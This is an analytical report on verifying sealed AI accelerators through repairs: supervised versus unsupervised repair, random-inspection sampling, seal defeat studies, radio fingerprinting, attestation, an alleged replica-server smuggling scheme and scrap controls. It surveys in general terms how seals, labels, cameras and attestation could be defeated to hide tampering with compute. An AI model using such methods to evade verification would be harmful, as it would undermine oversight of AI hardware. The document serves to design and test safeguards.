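Supervision delays repairs, and idle servers are expensive. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, with 20 failures an hour. If replacing a failed server takes a day, which Epoch AI calls pessimistic, 480 servers are out of use at any time. The article gives this as 0.3% of capacity, but 480 out of 125,000 is slightly under 0.4%.

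The calculation multiplies the number of failures per day by the days each one takes to resolve. A week's wait would leave 3,360 servers idle, or 2.7% of the cluster, and thirty days would leave 14,400 idle, or 11.5%. Epoch AI says the effect stays below 1% even if replacement takes several days, which is true up to about two and a half days.

These figures overstate the loss for sealed hardware. Epoch AI derived its rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from the Llama 3 interruptions, many of which needed no physical repair. That rate is equivalent to 17.5% of GPUs failing each year. The next table applies the same method to replacement rates from ordinary clusters, assuming that the whole server sits idle until an inspector comes.

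| Failures needing an opening, per GPU per year | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | Thirty-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% of servers idle | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 9% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 17.5% (Epoch AI, all failures) | 0.4% | 2.7% | 11.5% |

At the replacement rates that seem most likely for a mature cluster, 1% to 3%, even a month's wait puts no more than 2% of the servers out of service. With weekly visits, the share would be well under 1%. On these figures, supervision is practical even if inspectors have to travel. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out openings to reseat a part or replace anything other than an accelerator.

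The operator also needs spare servers to take over while others wait. The stock should be somewhat larger than the averages in the table because failures come in clusters. In Epoch AI's one-day case, about 530 spares, rather than the average of 480, would be enough 99% of the time. Under an agreement that covers the whole site, the spares would also have to be sealed and enrolled.

### Resident inspectors and batched repairs

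Large sites could house inspectors permanently. If each opening takes two inspectors four hours, a site with eight openings a day needs about 15 inspectors, and one with 25 a day needs about 46. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, including travel and housing, they would cost $18 million to $55 million over four years. Racks for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $4.3 billion at the GB200 NVL72 price, so inspectors would add 0.4% to 1.3%. This is within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne allow in typical cases, though the higher failure rate would use much of that allowance.

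Residents could attend a repair within hours, but they would spend months inside a rival's data centre, getting to know its routines and staff. That gives them more chances to spy, and the operator more chances to befriend or corrupt them. For inspectors who need to read a developer's code, Scher and Thiergart suggest using people who live on site and have limited communication with their home country. Repair witnesses see much less if the server is erased first, so rotating them regularly might be enough.

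Witnesses could also watch some repairs remotely through the verifier's cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted AI models to search surveillance video for violations, which would let a small team cover many openings. Someone would still have to attach the seal by hand, and a remote witness could see this only through the camera.

Batching is the other way to save inspectors' time. The operator leaves broken accelerators switched off, and inspectors come on fixed dates to open every rack that needs a repair. For a site of 100,000 accelerators in sealed racks of 72, with 3% failing each year, the results are:

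| Inspectors open racks | Openings per year | Average share of accelerators waiting for repair |
|---|---|---|
| After each failure | 3,000 | close to 0% |
| Monthly | 2,750 | 0.13% |
| Quarterly | 2,320 | 0.4% |
| Yearly | 1,230 | 1.5% |

Batching reduces the number of openings only slightly, because each rack has about two failures a year and inspectors will usually find just one broken accelerator in a rack they open. It mainly saves travel and standby time. Monthly visits would let one team serve several sites but would lose about an eighth of a percent of capacity. If each failure also stopped the other three accelerators in its tray, the shares in the last column would be about four times as large.

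At the same failure rate, a rack that stays shut for four years has an average of 5.8% of its accelerators out of use, compared with 1.5% if inspectors come even once a year. A failed pump, switch or other part that can stop a whole rack would still need a visit at short notice.

Small operators depend on visiting inspectors. A site with 1,000 accelerators would have about 30 failures a year, and two residents would add more than 5% to the cost of its racks over four years. If each repair waited thirty days for an inspector, an average of two or three of the site's 125 servers would be idle. Scher and Thiergart favour moving AI chips into fewer, larger facilities, whoever owns them, because this makes monitoring easier. It would also let more operators share a resident repair team.

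## Let the operator repair and look for tampering afterwards

Under the last of the four approaches, the operator's own technicians fix machines as they break and keep a record of the work. Inspectors come later, pick accelerators at random and examine them for tampering. Unlike supervised repairs, these repairs don't have to wait for an inspector, and a site with 1,000 accelerators does not need resident inspectors. The verifier gives up on preventing tampering and relies on the operator's fear of being caught.

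### Why inspectors can leave most machines alone

The argument depends on rule-breaking requiring many accelerators, because an operator who tampers with all of them leaves many traces and inspectors need to find only one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips log their own activity and that inspectors examine enough of them to catch at least one from each large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to smuggling. A data centre that can train a frontier model needs so many chips that random audits would probably expose any diversion.

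Petrie and Aarne extend the idea to enclosures. They accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection, partly because more machines need more technicians, any of whom might talk. They report no test of this. They expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted employees, but their example of corporate deception suggests that larger conspiracies are possible, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

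Baker and colleagues would put the verifier's monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and have inspectors routinely check a random sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes similar inspections of the accelerators themselves, often at random times and on short notice. Inspectors specify chips by their unique identifiers, the operator provides access, and the inspectors check the chips for tampering. Cameras and human informants would supplement these inspections.

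Repairs make tampering harder to detect, because a technician who opens a tamper-evident enclosure destroys the evidence it provided. If 3% of accelerators fail each year and technicians open a server for each one, about a fifth of the servers at a site with 100,000 accelerators will have broken seals after a year. Inspectors can check intact seals quickly, but they have to examine the hardware inside servers with broken ones.

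### How many accelerators to inspect

Suppose a site has N accelerators, the operator has tampered with m of them, and inspectors examine n chosen at random. Let d be the chance that an inspection of a tampered accelerator reveals the tampering. A single random inspection succeeds with probability dm/N. It fails with probability 1 − dm/N, and all n inspections fail with that probability raised to the power n. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore:

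P = 1 − (1 − dm/N)^n

If 1% of 100,000 accelerators have been tampered with and every inspection detects tampering when it is present, inspecting 300 accelerators gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that has been tampered with. If each inspection detects tampering only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and it takes 600 inspections to get back to 95%.

| Tampered accelerators out of 100,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance, d = 1 | Inspections for a 95% chance, d = 0.5 |
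|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 300 | 600 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The formula allows for inspectors picking the same accelerator twice, so it slightly overstates how many inspections they need. If they never picked the same one twice, they would need about 26,000 perfect inspections in the last row.

The number of inspections needed depends on the tampered share, so a site ten times as large needs no more inspections if the share is the same. An operator can therefore lower the risk of discovery by spreading the tampering over many sites. If 20 sites of 100,000 accelerators each contain 50 tampered ones, inspectors need about 6,000 inspections at any particular site to be 95% sure of finding tampering there. But 6,000 inspections across all 20 sites, or 300 at each, give the same chance of finding at least one tampered accelerator. *What does it take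 to catch a Chinchilla?* therefore suggests that an international verifier treat all operators as a single large one.

Whether this saves work compared with supervised repair depends on how much tampering the verifier can tolerate and how often it inspects. At a 3% failure rate, supervising every repair at the site would mean attending about 3,000 openings a year. One round of 300 inspections a year is a tenth of that, but the saving disappears if the verifier wants to detect tampering with 0.1% of accelerators or repeats the round every month.

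A 1% threshold is not especially strict. By the estimates in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 314 Nvidia H100s would need a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so 1,000 could finish it in about four months. Even 100 could train a model like PaLM, which Google released in 2022, within a year. These figures assume the chips run at full speed throughout, so real training runs would take longer.

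The inspections themselves would take little computing time. If each of 3,000 inspections stopped a server with eight accelerators for a day, the site would lose 0.07% of its yearly capacity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that each inspection idles 100 chips for a day, which would raise the loss to 0.8%.

### What an inspection could miss

The weakest part of the formula is d, because it rests on the assumption that inspectors miss tampering only by chance. An operator who knows how inspectors work will choose the method they are least likely to notice. If inspectors cannot detect one kind of tampering at all, d is zero for that kind, and 60,000 inspections will reveal no more of it than 300 would.

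*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that most attacks on hardware physically damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Altering firmware, however, leaves no physical damage. Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but the same paper warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. Inspectors therefore need to check both the chip's signed attestation messages and the chip itself.

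Inspectors also need to be sure they are looking at the right machine. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, look for altered labels, and use attestation from a running chip to confirm its identity.

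The most thorough examination destroys the accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware samples. The framework describes this level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Destroying 300 of a site's 100,000 accelerators each year would use up 1.2% of them over four years, within Petrie and Aarne's typical allowance of 1–2%. Destroying 3,000 a year would use up 12%, more than they allow even for systems required by regulation.

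If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of untampered accelerators, 3,000 inspections will produce about 30 false alarms, so the verifier needs a more careful second examination before it accuses anyone.

An operator that learns which accelerators the inspectors want might also report the tampered ones as broken or missing. Petrie and Aarne expect this from a company that tampers with only a few devices. The verifier can compare the number of missing units with the ordinary failure rate. If 3% of accelerators fail each year and each is missing for a week, only about one in 1,700 is missing at any moment. Two or more would be missing from a sample of 300 by chance in only about one of every 75 rounds. Requiring operators to keep failed accelerators on site for a minimum period would make the excuse harder to use.

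### Google's locked racks

Google has deployed the nearest equivalent, a system meant to protect its customers' data from people inside its data centres. Google designed it on the assumption that an attacker may already have legitimate access to the data centre floor, as a repair technician does. Google last updated its description of the system in May 2024 and warns that details may change.

Google removes or disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and monitors storage drives for tampering. Attestation helps keep unauthorised devices out of service where the hardware supports it. Google also keeps some racks behind locked doors with alarms. Machines report events such as login attempts, newly inserted devices and open enclosures, often through the baseboard management controller, a small computer that manages the server independently of its main processors.

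Software then checks these signals for high-risk combinations, which might include a rack door alarm together with a signal that a machine's chassis has been opened. When it finds one, the affected programs can shut down sensitive services and wipe their data, the network can isolate the rack, and the work can move to other machines.

This response suits repairs better than destroying the accelerators, as a tamper-responsive enclosure might. If a technician triggers it by mistake, the operator loses some running work but no hardware. Google does not explain how the system handles planned repairs, but moving the work elsewhere first would leave little to wipe.

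The main difference from a governance regime is that Google trusts its security team and guards against individuals on the floor, whereas a verifier has to guard against the whole company. Google could switch off its own alarms or edit the records, so the alarms would count as evidence only if they reached the verifier directly, signed by hardware that the operator cannot alter, such as a guarantee processor.

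The hardware that reports the alarms also needs protection. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that baseboard management controllers can install firmware and change how a server starts, and that researchers have found flaws that give attackers full remote access. They recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks firmware before it runs. Google uses one on some machines so that the controller can prove it started safely.

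Guo and Tomlinson also warn that frequent hardware failures add complexity and make monitoring and anomaly detection harder. Alarms from tampering would have to be distinguishable from those failures. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, so it does not yet offer a standard for physical inspections.

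### Rules that a few machines could break

Random inspection works poorly when a violation needs little hardware. To be 95% sure of finding a single tampered accelerator among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 95,000. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device might be enough to steal sensitive data, such as a model's weights, so sampling gives almost no protection against theft.

Small training runs cause a milder version of the problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many chips inspectors must check each year to have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The figures below are for an operator with 100,000 H100s that log their activity every ten days on average.

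| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Chips inspected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |

Halving the size of the run roughly doubles the number of inspections needed. Faster chips also increase the number, because the same run then needs fewer chips. So do better algorithms, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues similarly think that monitoring devices attached to chips suit rules under which a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern, which probably means the early stages of an agreement.

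### Guarantees about future use

Inspecting afterwards cannot stop a violation and may find it late. If the operator has tampered with 1% of the accelerators and inspectors spread 300 perfect inspections evenly over a year, the inspectors will take four months on average to find the first case. They would have a 36% chance of catching a 54-day job like Meta's Llama 3 run before it finished, and would need about 2,000 inspections a year to raise the chance to 95%.

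A late discovery still has value for claims about past use. Guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which conflicts with free repair.

The operator's technicians would need to suspend the tamper response for each repair, and an operator who wanted to break the rules could suspend it in the same way. Unsupervised repair inside the enclosure is therefore compatible only with tamper-evident protection.

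### A state that controls the site

A government has more ways to hide tampering than a company does. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation, so the risk of a leak may be smaller relative to the effort. It could also edit repair logs and control the cameras. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software could replace a live video feed with a synthetic one in real time. They suggest cryptographically authenticated cameras that film each other, together with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment.

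Sampling also covers only the machines on the list, so it is a poor way to find a hidden cluster. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran in buildings next to facilities they visited. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies.

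The verifier should at least draw its sample from its own enrolment records, not the operator's inventory. But if technicians replace accelerators with nobody watching, the verifier must rely on the operator's account when it adds each replacement to those records. The operator could avoid this by taking spares only from a stock the verifier has already enrolled, as it would when swapping whole sealed units.

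## How a new seal is verified, and how reliable seals are

All four approaches rely on seals, but the verifier has to trust them at different moments. If nobody reopens an enclosure, the verifier has to trust one seal, fitted before the hardware went into service. If the operator swaps whole units, the seals come from a manufacturer or a workshop. Under supervised repair, an inspector fits new seals in the data hall, perhaps thousands a year at a large site. If the operator repairs freely, its own technician closes the machine, and an inspector may not look at it for months.

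A new seal can mislead the verifier if it is a copy, or if somebody has opened it and closed it again without leaving a mark. Even a genuine, untouched seal can mislead if a technician added something to the server before sealing it.

### Checking the seal itself

The IAEA's traditional metal cap seal can be used only once. According to the IAEA, each seal has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before they attach it. At the next inspection they remove the seal, fit a new one and take the old one to headquarters, where staff check that it is authentic and intact.

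The delay is a serious problem for a repair, though it matters little for a container that stays closed between inspections. If headquarters found a week later that the old seal on a server was a forgery, a technician would already have opened the server, replaced a part and disturbed any traces of the earlier intruder. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the IAEA's search for a successor to the metal seal, which it had used in various forms for over 50 years. The paper lists more timely results as one benefit of checking seals in the field.

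The successor is a loop seal that inspectors can check on the spot by comparing it with reference photographs. The IAEA's software also records where the seal is, who attached or checked it, and when. A repair team could verify such a seal before the technician starts work.

Seals differ in what the inspector has to record and in how much of that record survives a repair.

| Type of seal | Record made at sealing | Later check | After a repair |
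|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Number and unique marking | Headquarters examines the removed seal | New seal and new record |
| Photographed loop seal | Reference photographs | Inspector compares them on site | New seal and new photographs |
| Passive fibre-optic loop | Image of the light pattern from the fibres | Inspector takes a second image and compares | New loop and new image |
| Electronic seal | Identity of the device and start of its log | Inspector reads the log for unexplained openings | Same device can close again, and the opening stays in the log |
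| Conductive mesh with a derived key | Matching public key | Enclosure signs a fresh random number | New wall and new key |
| Radio fingerprint | Radio measurement of the closed case | Sensors compare each new measurement with the first | Same case and new measurement |

The IAEA lets operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both. This saves inspectors a journey when the two steps happen in different places. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* discusses one such case, Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff would seal transport casks at one site and unseal them at another about once a day for decades. In a server repair, the technician removes the old seal and attaches the new one in the same room a few hours apart, so an inspector who has to attend one step can easily attend the other.

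### Seals under attack

The best-known tests of seals come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Roger Johnston led a team that tried to defeat them, meaning to get past each seal without leaving evidence that its inspection routine could detect. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports results from the 1990s for 94 designs from industry and the US government, most of them in wide use. The team defeated all 94 with tools and supplies that one person could easily carry.

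Researchers demonstrated 132 attacks on seals. On average, an attack took one well-practised person 4.3 minutes (ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes) and cost $56 (ranging from 15 cents to $750). A second attack on the same type of seal would cost less, because the attacker could reuse the equipment. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar in price added only about a second to the time needed to defeat a seal.

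Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 198 more seals. About a fifth of the seals the group studied over the years had some role in nuclear safeguards.

At the average speed, one person could get past the seals on all 12,500 servers at a large site in about 900 hours, or a little over five months of full-time work. Getting past the seals on 1% of them would take nine hours. Altering the servers would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne's argument that nobody could secretly tamper with a large share of a site therefore depends more on cameras, and on the number of people who would have to keep quiet, than on the seals.

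The Los Alamos results do not show how often inspectors would miss tampering in real inspections. The attackers had practised, and the paper has no data on how often working inspectors failed to spot a defeated seal. The results also provide little evidence about the types of seal that an AI agreement would probably use, since only three of the 94 seals were electronic and two used passive fibre optics. Johnston and Garcia believed that cheap changes would make most of the seals much harder to defeat, and that inspectors who knew the likely attacks and watched for them would detect far more tampering.

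According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a seal must pass a vulnerability assessment before the IAEA deploys it, and failing at that late stage can waste a long and expensive development. The paper describes assessing a seal while engineers are still designing it, which costs more and delays deployment. This process produced an adhesive label called VOID-3. Passing an assessment means that the assessors found no unacceptable weakness, which is weaker evidence of security when the likely attacker is a state with more time and money than they had.

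Enclosures around electronics have a better public record than tapes and loops. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, knew of no published attack that had defeated a state-of-the-art hardware security module, although researchers had defeated the tamper protection of two payment terminals. Petrie and Aarne mention that somebody broke an older IBM module. They think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack at $100,000 per server would be cheap for stealing one model but very expensive for hiding a large training run.

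### Measuring a fingerprint again

Staat and colleagues built an experimental system that could protect a whole server. Antennas inside a closed metal case send out radio waves, which reflect off everything in it, and the received signal serves as a reference fingerprint of the case and its contents. Opening the case, moving a cable or adding a chip changes the signal, and the system raises an alarm when a later measurement differs too much from the reference.

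After a repair, a radio system needs only a new reference measurement. This is an advantage over an enclosure wall with a conductive mesh, which cannot be resealed once opened.

Trust is most at risk when that new measurement is taken. Even an honest repair changes the fingerprint, because the accelerator is new and the cables have shifted slightly, so the old reference cannot distinguish an honest repair from a dishonest one. If a technician leaves an extra device in the case, the new reference includes it, and the system would treat the device as normal and raise the alarm if somebody removed it. A measurement that matches the old fingerprint just before the repair is still evidence that nobody had entered the case earlier. Once the repair begins, the verifier depends on whatever it checks before enrolling the server again.

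Staat and colleagues tested their prototype on a running server for ten days, using a robot to push 1-millimetre needles through holes in the lid. Laboratory measuring equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, and cheap off-the-shelf radio hardware at 90 to 108. They set the alarm threshold so that none of the normal readings would trigger it, so the lack of false alarms in the test does not predict how often a different server would raise one. For a site with 12,500 servers to have only one false alarm a week, each server would have to average about 240 years between false alarms.

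The reference must also stay valid as conditions change. The test server's processor temperatures varied by more than 20°C with the workload, and Staat and colleagues expect a unit shipped from a factory to undergo much wider temperature changes, as well as vibration and shocks. This favours measuring the reference on site, perhaps during the acceptance test, when the server is warm. The researchers suggest that gradually updating the reference could compensate for ageing, but warn that someone first needs to study how an attacker might exploit the updates.

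They also treat any loss of power to the sensors as a loss of integrity. If a power cut outlasted the batteries, every server at the site would need to be enrolled again at the same time.

### Checking what is behind the seal

The simplest check on the contents is for the verifier to compare the server with the parts list from its last enrolment. Only the parts named in the repair record should differ. With over 100 replaceable parts per machine, as at Google, the lists for 12,500 servers would have more than a million entries. Software can read many parts' identity numbers automatically, but a part can be made to report a false one, and simple parts such as cables may report none.

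Attestation gives stronger evidence for the parts that support it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators to sign measurements of the software they load at start-up with hardware-protected keys, so that a remote party can check the measurements without trusting the rest of the server. A valid signature does not show whether someone has added a component elsewhere on the board.

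Such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed leading companies' hardware security several times. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones with software several years out of date, which suggests some improvement.

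Attestation also depends on the seal. Baker and colleagues argue that secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved firmware, is useful for verification only if tampering with it leaves evidence. They also argue that verifiers would need random inspections unless the chip is tamper-proof. Strong attestation therefore would not justify weak seals.

Photographs and X-ray images can reveal an added component that is on no list. The verifier needs reference images of the same unit, because manufacturers sometimes change a board during production. A replacement accelerator needs its own reference images, taken before it went into the spares store. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a verifier's small monitoring devices, and expect the chips that analyse the data to be harder to scan fully. Scanning a whole AI server would presumably be harder still.

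Weighing is quicker but much less precise. A server with eight accelerators can weigh more than 100 kilograms, and the weight of a liquid-cooled one depends on how much coolant is left in it. Weighing the server could reveal a hollow replica but not an extra one-gram chip. Weighing a replacement accelerator before installation would be more informative.

The acceptance test can also provide evidence for the verifier. The repaired accelerator and its seven neighbours could run the same calculations, as in Meta's tests for silent data corruption, and the verifier could compare their results, speed and power consumption. This comparison would miss a hidden flaw that all eight share. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also have the operator's code converted to run on the verifier's own type of chip and check that the results roughly match. Emulating an AI chip in software would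 be a more direct check, but an expert they interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computing, which limits it to very small tests. None of these tests would reveal an alteration that stays inactive until after testing.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

Prosecutors' account of the Super Micro smuggling case describes what can happen when inspectors identify machines by their labels. The Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement of the charges, titled *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that large numbers of them went on to China without a licence. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas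 where the company claimed to be storing the real servers, including some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025.

The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, according to prosecutors, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that a second defendant helped manage what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the company had enough space for all its servers.

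Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial is set for March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. Most of the details remain allegations that no trial has tested.

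The charges do not mention tamper-evident seals, so the case is evidence about how well labels identify hardware. Inspectors of sealed hardware would also rely on labels when they read a number from a bag or a stored unit. Spare trays are the most vulnerable, because they are kept switched off in storage, much like the replicas in the warehouse. Inspectors could detect replicas by switching on a few randomly chosen spares and requesting a signed attestation from each. They would also need to disconnect each tray from outside networks, to ensure that the signature came from the tray being tested and not from a genuine one elsewhere.

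The evidence came from surveillance cameras rather than the labels. The cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, and the Justice Department published images from the footage.

### Layered checks and cryptographic identity

People usually respond to results like those from Los Alamos by saying that a verifier would never rely on one seal. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that any single tool will be impossible to evade, and recommend combining several. For exported chips, they suggest continuously checking each chip's location by how quickly it answers trusted servers, inspecting periodically by video, and visiting sites that are high-risk or where something looks wrong.

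A repaired server could have similar layers of protection, so a cheat would have to copy the seal, match the photographs and produce a valid signature from the right place. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator could frequently send a signal confirming that it is intact, so that the verifier can investigate if a signal stops. Any gap caused by a repair would have to match the repair record.

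If three checks each caught 70% of altered servers and their failures were independent, 2.7% of altered servers would pass all three. The checks provide much less protection if they share a weakness. For example, Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their location check has limited use during shipping and storage, when a label may be the main identification. Several digital checks may also depend on the same private key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

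A cryptographic identity is still much harder to fake than a sticker, but a flaw in the identity is harder to correct. A verifier that discovers a weak seal can fit a better one at the next inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in chips they have already made, and that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A guarantee processor separate from the accelerator would limit this cost, because the parties could replace the processor and keep the accelerator.

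### A blind trial

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether inspectors can distinguish an honestly repaired AI server from an altered one. To test this, one team of technicians could repair and reseal real servers, secretly altering some of them, and a second team could inspect each server without knowing how many were altered. The technicians should know the full inspection procedure and choose their own alterations. Staat and colleagues recommend this kind of test for their radio system, in which outsiders who know how it works try to defeat it.

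The trial would need at least 60 altered servers and about 300 honest repairs. If inspectors found all 60 altered servers, the organisers could be 95% confident that the detection rate for those kinds of alteration was above 95%. If inspectors found 54, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. If none of the honest repairs raised suspicion, the false alarm rate would probably be below 1%, or fewer than 30 servers wrongly suspected in 3,000 openings a year.

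If two inspectors spent four hours on each of the 360 repairs, the work would take 2,880 working hours, or about 12 weeks for a team of six. The organisers could use 36 servers ten times each, restoring and re-enrolling them between rounds. At the per-accelerator price of a GB200 NVL72 rack, the servers would cost about $12 million, but retired machines would be good enough for most of the trial.

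The organisers should record which check caught each alteration, and run separate groups, one with ordinary tools and one with a well-equipped laboratory. They should also repeat the trial with a witness watching every repair. If inspectors found nearly all the altered servers even without witnesses, an agreement could let operators make repairs unsupervised, with inspections afterwards. If inspectors succeeded only with witnesses, supervision would be worthwhile. If they did badly in both trials, a verifier would have little reason to trust any server resealed on site, and operators would have to swap sealed units whole or leave their racks shut.

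## What happens to failed parts that leave the site

A new seal protects the accelerators that stay on site, but each repair leaves a broken one to dispose of. Scher and Thiergart propose locating every AI chip once and then monitoring it. A failure gives the operator a legitimate reason to remove a chip from monitoring. At a 3% annual failure rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators removes about 3,000 a year.

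A discarded accelerator may still contain cryptographic keys, or have a fault that a good workshop can repair. Anyone who repaired slightly more than a tenth of the accelerators the site discards each year would have the 314 H100s needed to finish a training run of 10^25 operations in a year, without anyone counting the operations.

### Broken accelerators that work again

Firms in China already repair accelerators without the manufacturer's help. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia chips the United States bans from export to China, mostly H100s. One repairs up to 500 a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each and tests them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price. They diagnose and repair faults in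 circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts.

Sources in the trade told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, 20–50% of GPUs would need repair each year, far more than the 9% at the top of the range for ordinary clusters. The figure is a poor guide to a new cluster because repair firms see mostly broken machines and count small jobs such as fan repairs, and because some of the chips had been running around the clock for years. But it suggests that many "failed" accelerators have faults worth fixing. The share of repairs that succeed is unknown.

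An accelerator that is beyond repair can still supply parts. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs.

High prices in China make these repairs worthwhile. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000. With the usual eight accelerators per server, that is about $10,000 each, several times the repair fee. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that newer servers cost up to $3.4 million there, five to six times the American price. Stricter enforcement makes new chips scarcer, which makes broken ones more valuable.

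Old accelerators that operators retire in working order are a larger problem than failed ones. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017. The cluster had 58 incidents, and only eight needed a new device: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper reports a yearly failure rate of 6.25%, which is all eight replacements divided by the number of GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%, although a single failure is too few to measure it well. If the site with 100,000 accelerators replaces its whole fleet after four years, it will discard far more working accelerators than the 12,000 that failed, so rules for scrap have to cover both working and failed parts.

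### A return, step by step

A failed accelerator can go wrong for the verifier at every stage between the rack and the shredder.

| Step | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The operator declares a working accelerator dead | The verifier tests it before removal and again on arrival |
| Removal | Keys or data stay in the chip | The operator erases what still responds, and the verifier revokes the chip's key |
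| Shipping | Somebody substitutes an older dead accelerator | Sealed packaging, and photographs taken at both ends |
| Failure analysis | Staff extract a key or take parts | A witness watches the opening and accounts for every part |
| Refurbishment | Two devices use the same identity | The verifier enrols the repaired unit afresh |
| Scrap | A dealer revives the chip or strips it | A witness watches its destruction |
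| Replacement | More accelerators arrive than leave | The verifier matches each arrival to a return |

Revoking the failed part's key blocks new certificates, but someone who later extracts the key in a laboratory could sign false ones and backdate them to before the failure. To prevent this, the verifier can save a copy or a short cryptographic fingerprint of every genuine certificate when the part is removed, then reject any certificate with an earlier date that isn't in its records.

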